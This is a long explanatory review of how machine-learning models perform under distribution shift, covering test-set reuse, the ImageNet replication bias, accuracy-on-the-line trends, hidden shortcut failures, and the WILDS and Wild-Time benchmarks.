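The best submissions are the most likely to have overfitted, so the researchers also looked at the top 10% separately. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, this group's public scores were only about one point higher than its private scores. In a speech-recognition competition with almost as many submissions, the private scores were slightly higher. Many competitions had more gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, particularly among the top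 submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. However, the calculation ignored that similar submissions tend to have similar gaps, and even a tiny gap is statistically significant with test sets this large.

The larger gaps mostly came from competitions with non-random splits or very little test data. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) discusses these results in a section titled "Surprisingly, Overfitting Was Not the Main Issue".

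Thousands of submissions did little harm, even though 1,000 random guesses can inflate a score by ten points, partly because nobody was trying to exploit the test set. Recht and colleagues suggest that the usual training methods produce a fairly narrow range of models, so researchers have few ways to fit the test images by accident. Researchers may also tend to build on a new model only when it clearly beats the best so far, which limits how much they learn from the test set. Finally, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that reusing a test set does less damage when there are many classes, and ImageNet has 1,000.

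In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang measure how narrow the range of models is. They count the bits needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test set. At most 2¹⁰⁰ models can have a 100-bit description. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of them at once, limits the error in the score to 2.7 points on 50,000 test images.

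Tuning can still do harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of automated searches for the best training settings, found at least some overfitting to the validation data in about 40% of searches. The risk of overfitting is greater for developers with a few hundred test cases, as in many medical studies, than for ImageNet researchers with 50,000.

### How clear the images are

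If reuse explains little of the drop, the new images must differ from the old ones. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidate photographs to see how much the choice of images matters. One used only photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other used the ten most frequently selected photographs in each class.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
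|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 with the same workers. All three new sets came from Flickr, and the researchers had checked their labels by hand. Choosing different correctly labeled images still changed average accuracy by 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets. Years of work on the models had produced a gap of about the same size between the weakest and strongest networks they tested, leaving out AlexNet and similar models.

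Based on the selection frequencies in the table, the matched set should have been slightly easier than the original, but models did almost 12 points worse on it.

### A bias in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains most of the accuracy drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select an image, and the errors in these estimates don't cancel out when researchers use them to match two different collections of images.

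Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph, clear ones that 90% of people would select and murky ones that 50% would. Suppose 80% of the original ImageNet images are clear, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered them, but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are. Now take the photographs that seven of ten workers selected. By Bayes' theorem, about 66% of those from ImageNet are clear, but only about 11% of those from Flickr are. Matching Flickr images to ImageNet images at a measured selection frequency of 0.7 therefore replaces mostly clear images with mostly murky ones.

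The average frequencies of 0.73 and 0.71 could not show this, because they came from the same votes that Recht and colleagues had used to pick the images. An image that had scored high by chance kept its high score in the average. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes, from 40 workers per image. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the researchers hired only workers with good records, but the new images now appear less clear than the originals. The bias also appears in the original votes. When the researchers repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, which makes the measurement noisier, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

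They then estimated how models would have done if the selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images to the old frequencies, as in the day and night calculation in the previous section, cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because forty votes still give a noisy measure of an image's selection frequency. A standard correction, which estimates the bias from how the result changes when votes are left out, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

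The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting, other differences between the images, or more noise of the same kind. Engstrom and colleagues did not account for some workers selecting more images than others, and they suspect that this variation explains part of the remainder. Their correction also lowers the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 in their own fit to 1.01 ± 0.09. So the evidence no longer shows that gains on the original test set come with larger gains on the new one, but there is still no sign that gains on the new set level off as models improve.

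The lower scores are still correct, and PNASNet gets only 72.2% of those 10,000 photographs right. The correction changes the explanation for the drop, but the new explanation is hardly more comforting for anyone planning to deploy a model. Accuracy fell by about 8 points because the new images were slightly less clear, and a team that was trying hard to match the original images didn't notice the difference. A hospital or a camera operator would rarely check nearly as carefully.

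### Several right answers, and newer models

Many photographs show more than one of ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object, but the usual scoring accepts only one label for each photograph. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) compares the accuracy of 315 models on the old validation set and the new matched set. With the usual scoring, the models lost about 6 to 14 points of accuracy on the new set. When any valid label counted as right, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. The researchers conclude that the drop comes largely from the scoring.

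That conclusion is probably too strong. The extra labels for the old and new images came from two separate projects with different procedures. By these labels, 48% of the new images have more than one right answer, compared with 16% of the old ones. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier check of 1,000 images from each set, which found 34.4% for the new images and 30.0% for the old. If the people who relabelled the new images accepted more labels per image, that alone would shrink the gap by giving models more ways to be right.

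The study is also the best guide to how models released after 2019 perform on the rebuilt test set, though the models it names date from about 2023 or earlier. The line fitted in 2019 predicts that any model will lose at least 9 points, even one with a perfect score on the original test set, so the models that lost only about 6 points did better than the line predicts.

Scores on the rebuilt set are hard to find for models from 2025 and 2026. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on the original validation set for a simple classifier trained on top of a large pretrained network. The 2019 line predicts 78.9% for that model on the new images, while a 6-point drop would give about 83%. The higher figure is perhaps the better guess, because the line is based on much weaker models and has already underestimated some later ones.

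## When better test scores bring better field scores

On the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, a model's score on the original test closely predicted its score on the new one. Those shifts were small, and most of the models were neural networks of similar design. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, including some of partly trained versions. The OOD data included new photographs, images with artificial fog, pictures from unfamiliar wildlife cameras and satellite images from later years. On most of these shifts, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy almost exactly, a pattern now known as *accuracy on the line*.

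### Straightening the trend

The trend is much straighter when both accuracies go through Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function from the previous section, also called the *probit*. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the offset is zero, as in one of the paper's simulations. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, so the predicted OOD accuracy is Φ(0.90), or 81.5%.

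| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% |

When test accuracy is already high, small further gains bring larger improvements in the field. Raising in-distribution accuracy from 95% to 99% adds more than seven points of out-of-distribution accuracy.

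Miller and colleagues measure the fit by R², the share of the variation in (rescaled) OOD scores that the line accounts for:

| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with fog added | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
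| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

These figures are high partly because the models vary so much in quality. An R² of 0.984 still leaves errors about one-eighth as large as the spread among the models. Errors of that size hardly matter when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but they could easily put two of the best models in the wrong order.

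### Moving along the line and leaving it

Most development choices only moved a model along the line. On CIFAR-10, the researchers varied network size and training algorithm settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on as little as 1% of the data. The fit stayed at 0.99 each time. Older methods, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, fell on the same line as modern networks. So a large network stopped early and a small one trained to the end had about the same OOD accuracy if their ID accuracies were equal.

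This makes the line a useful baseline for methods meant to make models more robust. A model's *effective robustness* is its actual OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. With the line in the first table, a model with 90% ID accuracy and 85% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 3.5 points. A model with 95% ID accuracy and 87.5% OOD accuracy does better in the field but has no effective robustness, since any ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would do as well. Miller and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a wide range of robustness methods failed to beat ordinary training on several natural shifts.

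Training on different data sometimes helped. OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, were above the line on all the natural ImageNet shifts in the study. Pretraining on ImageNet moved satellite models along the same line but put wildlife models on a different one. The researchers guess that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with pictures from an unfamiliar wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

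Higher effective robustness does not always mean a better model, though. Replacing half of a yes-or-no model's answers with coin flips would lower its ID accuracy from 95% to 72.5% and its OOD accuracy from 87.5% to 68.8%. The line predicts only 66.2% OOD accuracy for a model with 72.5% ID accuracy, so the altered model has gained 2.5 points of effective robustness. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting ID and OOD accuracy together, which would show that both had fallen.

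### Why a line might appear

The theory in the second section offers only loose bounds, and they can't explain why OOD accuracy is so predictable yet so different from ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues show how both can happen in a simple case. Suppose there are two equally common classes and each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs from one class scatter around a centre μ and inputs from the other around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds them up, and answers according to the sign of the total. If θ has length 1, the total for the first class has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ, so:

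Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

In the field, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. The same calculation gives:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it is tiny when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. In the paper's simulation d is 100,000, so θ·Δ is typically about 0.003.

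The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the particular model. An adversary who knew θ could choose Δ to point against it, and the line would disappear. Pretraining data that contain information about Δ could put a model above the line, which is one possible explanation for the CLIP results.

The line can also break down when the random variation in the inputs changes in shape as well as size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel, but 0.93 when it had the same correlations between pixels as the images. This supports the account, but developers can't use it to predict which real shifts will produce a line. The researchers could not explain what makes fog so different from pixel noise.

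### Shifts without a line

The most worrying exception was Camelyon17, a set of lymph node tissue images in which models look for breast cancer that has spread. The training images came from three hospitals and the OOD images from another, which stained and imaged its tissue differently. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, and also after pretraining on ImageNet. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced it considerably.

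Some of the scatter may come from having so few independent slides. The 302,436 training images are small patches cut from only 30 slides, and the 85,054 OOD images come from ten, which makes many of the images similar. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by filling the data with altered copies of a few pictures, OOD accuracy became more variable, especially when the copies were in the test set. Whatever the cause, ID accuracy would have been of little use to a hospital choosing among these models.

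### When the trend reverses

A higher test score can even go with a lower field score. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that this can happen when three conditions combine:

- Some training labels are wrong, and the model has memorized them by training until it makes no errors on the training data.
- The inputs contain many *nuisance features*, which have no real bearing on the answer, or shortcuts that crowd out the real signal.
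- The shift moves the nuisance features in a direction that works against the model's weights.

A mislabelled example contradicts the real signal, so a model can fit it only by putting weight on nuisance features. Adding training data helps the model learn the signal, which raises ID accuracy, but it also adds wrong labels for the model to memorize. In a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when 20% of labels were flipped, and raised both when the labels were clean.

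The simulation is a rather unfair test, because the researchers built each shift from the trained model's own weights and moved the nuisance features against them. That is close to the adversarial case in which Miller and colleagues' argument fails. When the shift was nearly perpendicular to the weights, as a random shift would be, the usual upward trend returned.

The image experiments are better evidence because every network faced the same shift. In the first, networks judged whether a handwritten digit was below five and could use the digit's colour as a shortcut. All the networks fitted their training labels perfectly. On test images where colour was a less reliable guide, OOD accuracy rose as ID accuracy rose when there was little label noise, but fell as ID accuracy rose when there was a lot.

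The second experiment used about 400 networks and satellite images of five kinds of site. Each kind of site was paired with a region of the world, and 90% of the training images followed this pairing, so the networks could use region as a shortcut. The researchers also corrupted labels with a probability of one half. The OOD images were from later years and did not follow the pairing.

| Training labels | Region shortcut | Fitted every training label | ID–OOD trend |
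|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Upward |
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | Downward |
| Noisy | Yes | No | Upward, but weaker |
| Noisy | No | Yes | Almost none |

Corrupting half the labels is extreme, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much noise it takes to reverse the trend in an ordinary dataset. The third row is still useful, because a developer who knows that some labels are wrong can check whether the model has fitted them all. If it has, stopping training earlier or using a smaller network may restore the upward trend.

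### Do clean lines hide shortcuts?

If models raised their test scores by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere, the highest scorers should do worst in the field. Many researchers therefore take a close positive linear relationship between test and field accuracy as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the relationship instead reflects a limitation of the benchmarks, because most popular out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets do not contain the kind of shift that would make a shortcut fail.

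Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Suppose one model relies on the lung's appearance and is right 85% of the time everywhere, while another relies only on the tube and is right 95% of the time on the original data. At a new hospital where the tube gives the right answer 90% of the time, the second model still scores higher, and the benchmark makes relying on the tube look harmless. The second model does worse only where the tube gives the right answer less than 85% of the time, for instance on X-rays taken before treatment. Salaudeen et al. derive this kind of condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation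 Learning*: the shortcut's link with the answer must reverse or become sufficiently weak.

The line disappears when the 2025 paper's conditions hold, but the paper's audit found that most leading OOD datasets still have one. The researchers recommend giving priority to benchmarks without a line. That is a reasonable first filter, but a missing line alone doesn't make a dataset a good test for shortcuts, because the line can also be missing for other reasons, such as the pixel noise above or perhaps Camelyon17's small number of slides.

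A clean linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy across a whole benchmark can also hide failures on parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one got right. They then used an algorithm to search for subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse, and checked each subset with models not used in the search.

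On chest X-rays from a hospital system that had supplied no training data, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The search that found this subset also found negative correlations in about 40% of the images from one Camelyon17 hospital, but in only 6% of a set of sketches. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so hard images alone don't explain the result. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

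This may be less serious than it sounds, because a correlation shows the direction and consistency of a trend but not its size. Suppose the model with the higher test score is 3 points less accurate than another on 77% of patients and 20 points more accurate on the rest. It is still 2.3 points more accurate overall. The subsets are also hard to describe. The X-ray subset had somewhat more patients with certain pleural conditions (68% against 61%), but a hospital couldn't use that difference to identify the affected patients. The preprint calls the upward trend "often" an artefact of aggregation, while Salaudeen and colleagues say in the conference version that it "can be" one, which is easier to defend.

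Defenders of the line can reply that a correlation that keeps working in new places isn't spurious in any sense that matters for average accuracy. Evidence from outside image recognition supports them. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used every available feature were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to features that plausibly cause the outcome.

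The two sides largely answer different questions. The line is good evidence for a buyer who wants the best average accuracy at hospitals like those in a benchmark, whatever features the models use, but it is poor evidence that a model will find a collapsed lung before anyone has inserted a chest tube. Testing that requires X-rays of untreated patients, with their results reported separately because a good average could hide a failure on them.

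### Choosing a model and quoting its accuracy

Where models' held-out and field scores follow a line, a buyer can choose the model with the higher held-out score, provided its lead is larger than the sampling error and the usual scatter around the line. Miller and colleagues think that if a line holds on one shift, it is reasonable to expect one on similar shifts. The Camelyon17 results are a reason to check this with labelled field data.

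Held-out accuracy doesn't determine field accuracy, even when the ranking is reliable. With a slope of 0.7 and no offset, a model with 95% ID accuracy gets 87.5% in the field. With a slope of 1 and an offset of −1, the same model gets 74%. Both lines rank every model in the same order, so the ranking can't show which line applies. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, makes the same point before proposing a way to estimate OOD accuracy from how often models agree with each other. A later section covers that method.

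Without such a method, fixing the slope and height takes labelled field cases. Suppose a hospital labels 400 of its own X-rays and runs five models of varying quality on them. This measures each model's field accuracy to within about five points, and the hospital can fit a line relating held-out accuracy to field accuracy. If a vendor then offers a sixth model trained on the same data, the hospital can use the line to estimate its field accuracy from its held-out score. But if the 400 X-rays happen to be unusually easy or hard, the whole line may be too high or too low, and adding more models won't correct this because they are all tested on the same X-rays. A model pretrained on other data may not fall on the line at all.

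## Benchmarks that hold out whole hospitals, cameras and countries

A developer with data from several hospitals can simulate deployment at a new one by leaving one hospital out of training and testing on it. WILDS applies this idea to ten tasks and records the domain of every example, such as its hospital. Most WILDS datasets put each domain entirely in either the training set or the test set, whereas a random split would put images from every hospital in both. Some datasets also or instead test for subpopulation shift by reporting the score for the worst-performing group.

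Koh and colleagues first measured how models do after ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training examples pooled together.

### Tumours, wildlife and online comments

Camelyon17, the set of lymph node images from the previous section, comes from five hospitals. Networks trained on images from three of them correctly classified 93.2% of held-out images from those three, but only 70.3% of images from a fourth.

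The researchers chose the fourth hospital for the test because its images looked the most different. The same networks scored 84.9% at the fifth, which the researchers used to pick settings and decide when to stop training. That use inflates the score somewhat, but a team that had tested only there would have expected a much smaller loss of accuracy. A developer with no spare hospital would have picked settings using held-out images from the three training hospitals. When Koh and colleagues tried this, accuracy was 98.7% at the training hospitals and 65.8% at the fourth. The first figure was higher than when they used the fifth hospital to pick settings, but the second was no better and perhaps worse.

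The wildlife dataset has 203,029 pictures from 323 motion-triggered cameras, and the model must name the species or report that the picture is empty. Training used 243 of the cameras, and the test used 48 others. The main measure is *macro F1*. For each species, F1 combines PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all species equally, so a species with ten pictures counts as much as one with ten thousand. It fell from 47.0 out of 100 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. A park tracking an endangered species would probably notice the change of cameras, though one that cares mostly about common animals might hardly notice it.

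The researchers used another 32 new cameras to choose settings. On these, accuracy was 62.7%, about 9 points lower than on the test cameras, while macro F1 was 37.4, about 6 points higher, even though the researchers had split the cameras between the two groups at random. The test set's 42,791 pictures come from only 48 cameras, so for judging performance at new sites it is closer to a sample of 48.

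In the comments dataset, CivilComments, only the articles that people were commenting on are new in the test set. The model labels comments as toxic or not, and it was right 92.2% of the time on average. Koh and colleagues also measured accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. On the worst of these 16 groups, accuracy was 56.0%.

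Part of that 36-point gap arises because toxic comments are a minority and the model missed many of them. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight in training raised accuracy on the worst group to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points. The remaining errors included many false alarms. A model trained to balance the two classes wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless comments mentioning Christians, but 28% of harmless comments mentioning Black people.

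The other seven datasets also show gaps:

| Task | What the test changes | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a genetic treatment from cell images | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Predict molecules' biological activity | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4% | 27.2% |
| Find wheat heads in field photographs | Country | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
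| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Estimate wealth from satellite images | Country, worse of urban and rural | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Predict star ratings from Amazon reviews | Reviewer at the 10th percentile | Accuracy | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Complete computer code | Software project | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

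*Average precision* is PPV averaged over alarm thresholds, from the strictest to one loose enough to catch every true case.

These scores are baselines from 2021 or earlier, and most probably understate what is possible. In an earlier competition on the cell images, the best entrants were almost perfectly accurate on the same new batches. They used larger networks and more of the image data, and exploited the fixed layout of the laboratory plates. Across repeated training runs, the baseline scores varied only slightly more on out-of-distribution data than on in-distribution data.

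### Harder data or unfamiliar data

A model can score lower on new data because its training data didn't include similar examples, or because the new data are harder for any model. Both can apply to photographs of wheat. Models trained on European fields scored 77.1% on other European photographs and 51.2% on photographs from North America and Australia. But wheat heads are harder to tell apart where the plants grow close together, so a model might do badly on some of those fields even if it had trained on them.

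To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Koh and colleagues moved half of the test photographs into the training set, removed an equal number of existing ones, and tested on the other half. The model trained on this mix scored 63.3%, while the Europe-only model scored 49.6% on the same photographs. Difficulty can't explain that 13.7-point gap, so unfamiliarity accounts for roughly half of the original drop.

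The researchers ran similar comparisons on other datasets, and they didn't always shrink the gap:

| Dataset | Raw drop | Drop against a model that had trained on some target data |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | 25.9 points | 13.7 points |
| Land use, worst region | 26.0 points | 16.3 points |
| Tumour images | 22.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Cell images | 6.0 points | 9.9 points |

For the cell images, the raw drop in accuracy understates the effect of the new batches, because they happened to contain more of the cell type that models handle best. For the tumour images, the researchers could use only one of the test hospital's ten slides for training. Adding it still raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, and more slides would probably have raised it further.

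If a model trained on the mixture does well on both the old and new data, that also shows λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is small.

A hospital deciding whether to install a model as it stands should look at the raw drop, because that includes any loss of accuracy caused by its cases being harder. The controlled drop roughly indicates how much the model could improve there if the hospital added its own images to the training set.

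The wealth estimates also had this control, bringing the total to five of the ten datasets. For the wildlife cameras and the software projects, Koh and colleagues relied on random assignment of many domains to training and testing, which should make the two sets of domains about equally hard. For the molecules, they compared the split by structure with an ordinary random split.

The comparisons for the comments and the Amazon reviews don't control for difficulty. Their "in-distribution" figure is an average over everyone, while their "out-of-distribution" figure is for a group or reviewer on which the model does poorly. On the Amazon data, accuracy varied about as much among reviewers in the training set as among new ones, so the 18-point gap in the table is not caused by moving to new reviewers.

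Some of a gap like that is due to chance. In a similar experiment with Yelp reviews, accuracy was 71.5% on average and 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. With only 25 test reviews per reviewer, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1% even if all reviewers had been equally easy to predict. That accounts for 11.4 of the 15.5 points between the average and the 10th percentile.

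In the satellite images, the shifts in time and region together lowered accuracy more than either did alone. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% on images from before 2013 to 53.0% on images from 2016 onwards, but in Africa it fell from 69.1% to 32.3%. Africa had been one of the best regions on the older images, so testing every region only on data from the training years would not have revealed a problem there.

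### Shifts that did little harm

Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if standard models did much worse on its out-of-distribution test. That rule is sensible for a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, but it means the performance gaps on the ten datasets can't show how often a new hospital or country hurts performance. The researchers also published several candidates they had rejected, which is less common and at least as useful for this question.

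One was a set of dashboard photographs, for which the model reports whether each of nine kinds of object, such as buses and pedestrians, is present. Models trained on images from New York were 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% accurate in California. Models trained on a mixture of day and night images did slightly better on images taken outside daylight hours (89.7%) than on the mixture (87.1%). The researchers suspect that performance would drop more on harder tasks, since earlier studies of the same photographs found drops when models had to draw a box around each object.

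Accuracy on product reviews was also fairly stable over time. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 predicted the star ratings of reviews from 2014 to 2018 with 76.0% accuracy, and a model trained on the later years did at most 1.1 points better in any year. On Yelp, the largest loss in accuracy over a similar period was about 3 points.

Changing the product category had mixed effects. A model trained on reviews of books, films, kitchenware and electronics scored 75.4% on those categories and 91.2% on gift cards, which were not in its training data. It scored 7.8 points lower on clothing than a model trained on clothing reviews. The same comparison showed a 2-point gap for pet supplies, and on most other new categories the model scored only slightly lower or no lower. Some of the comparison models had much less training data, though, which could have lowered their scores and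 hidden a loss.

One of the rejected datasets used records of New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy, under which police stopped pedestrians they suspected of carrying a weapon. The model predicted whether each person stopped had one. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, 36% of the White pedestrians it flagged were carrying one, compared with 18% of the Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% of the Black pedestrians.

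The disparity was large but did not come from distribution shift. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, so the training data did not contain too few of them. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians had a PPV of 13.1% for them, no better than before. Koh and colleagues, who say they oppose the policy, suggest that biased policing made the records noisier for some groups. Police also found weapons on the Black people they stopped about a fifth as often as on the White people they stopped, and this lower prevalence by itself lowers PPV.

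### Training on the past and testing on the future

Almost every deployed model is used on data from a later period than its training data, even if it stays at the same site. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled five dated datasets, trained models on the earlier years and tested them on the later ones. They too chose datasets on which performance dropped sharply, and they wanted the data to change gradually.

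| Task | Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook portraits | Accuracy | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | Accuracy | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | Accuracy | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital | AUROC | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Topic of a news headline | Accuracy | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | Accuracy | 53.8% | 45.9% |

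The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops here average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the earlier scores. The figure for deaths in hospital is uncertain because it comes from three training runs whose results had a standard deviation of 0.09.

Models don't always get steadily worse with age. The yearbook models were trained on portraits from before 1970, yet they did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. A team that found such a model failing in the early 1980s could have been wrong to expect it to do even worse a decade later.

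### Training methods designed for shift

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to ordinary training that use the domain labels. Koh and colleagues tested three:

- CORAL penalizes a network when its internal features have different averages or correlations in different domains.
- IRM penalizes features for which the best final classifier would differ from one domain to another.
- Group DRO trains on whichever domain or group currently has the highest loss.

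CORAL, IRM and group DRO all helped on the online comments, where group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. But balancing toxic and harmless comments alone reached 69.2%. On the other nine datasets, the only improvement was 1.8 points from CORAL on the wildlife cameras. Some losses were large, with CORAL lowering accuracy on tumour images at a new hospital from 70.3% to 59.5% and IRM lowering accuracy on the cell images from 29.9% to 8.2%.

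Training for a known change seems to help more than using a general-purpose penalty. Tumour images differ between hospitals mainly in the colour of the stain, and Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on the same slides in which varying the stain colours during training closed the gap. This approach requires developers to know that stain is the problem, and it won't protect against changes nobody anticipated.

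Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods, and none beat ordinary training consistently. Some did well on one task and badly on another. Updating a model year by year, for example, raised accuracy on the research papers from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on the satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%.

Newer specialized methods still improve little on ordinary training, at least for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialized methods under the same conditions. In one task, models learned to recognize actions from two of three sources (humans, animals and cartoons) and were tested on the third. With video and sound as inputs, accuracy averaged 68.9% for ordinary training, 71.0% for the best specialized method,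 and 92.8% for a model trained on the source it was tested on.

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ordinary training marginal. That is fair for most of their tasks, but in diagnosing motor faults the best method scored 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training. A model trained on the target conditions reached 99.9%. It is also hard for a developer to know which method to pick. The method that did best at recognizing kitchen activities from video and sound came last on the motors, slightly behind ordinary training.

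### Holding out sources in text classification

Researchers can hold out a whole source from any dataset that combines several, as they did in two 2026 audits of text classifiers with nearly perfect test scores.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles. All the real articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. Each article also has a subject label, and the two classes share no labels, so a classifier given only the label made no mistakes.

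After Verma removed the labels, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles, F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words as well still left it at 0.926. The classifier could apparently detect the agency's general writing style, which deleting individual words would not remove.

The score fell further when the topics changed. Training on US politics and similar subjects, then testing on subjects that included world news, lowered average precision from 0.9995 to 0.9475 and F1 from 0.991 to 0.807. Most of the fall in F1 came from a change in the proportions of real and fake articles. When Verma resampled the test set to restore the old proportions, F1 was 0.943. The audit treats the 5.2-point fall in average precision as a real loss of ability, but average precision also depends on the proportions, because PPV does, so the true loss may be smaller.

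Testing on later articles from the same collection made almost no difference. That fits the style-based explanation, since the articles still came from the same kinds of publisher. A team worried about its classifier going out of date could have passed this test and learned little about how the classifier would handle another publisher.

DistilBERT, a more powerful pretrained language model, had an F1 of 0.999 on familiar topics but lost 12.9 points of average precision on the new ones, compared with 5.2 for the simple word-based classifier. On a separate collection of short political claims, all the models had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and none did better than always giving the more common answer. This was a severe test because short claims are very different from news articles, but a model that had learned to recognize falsehood should have done better.

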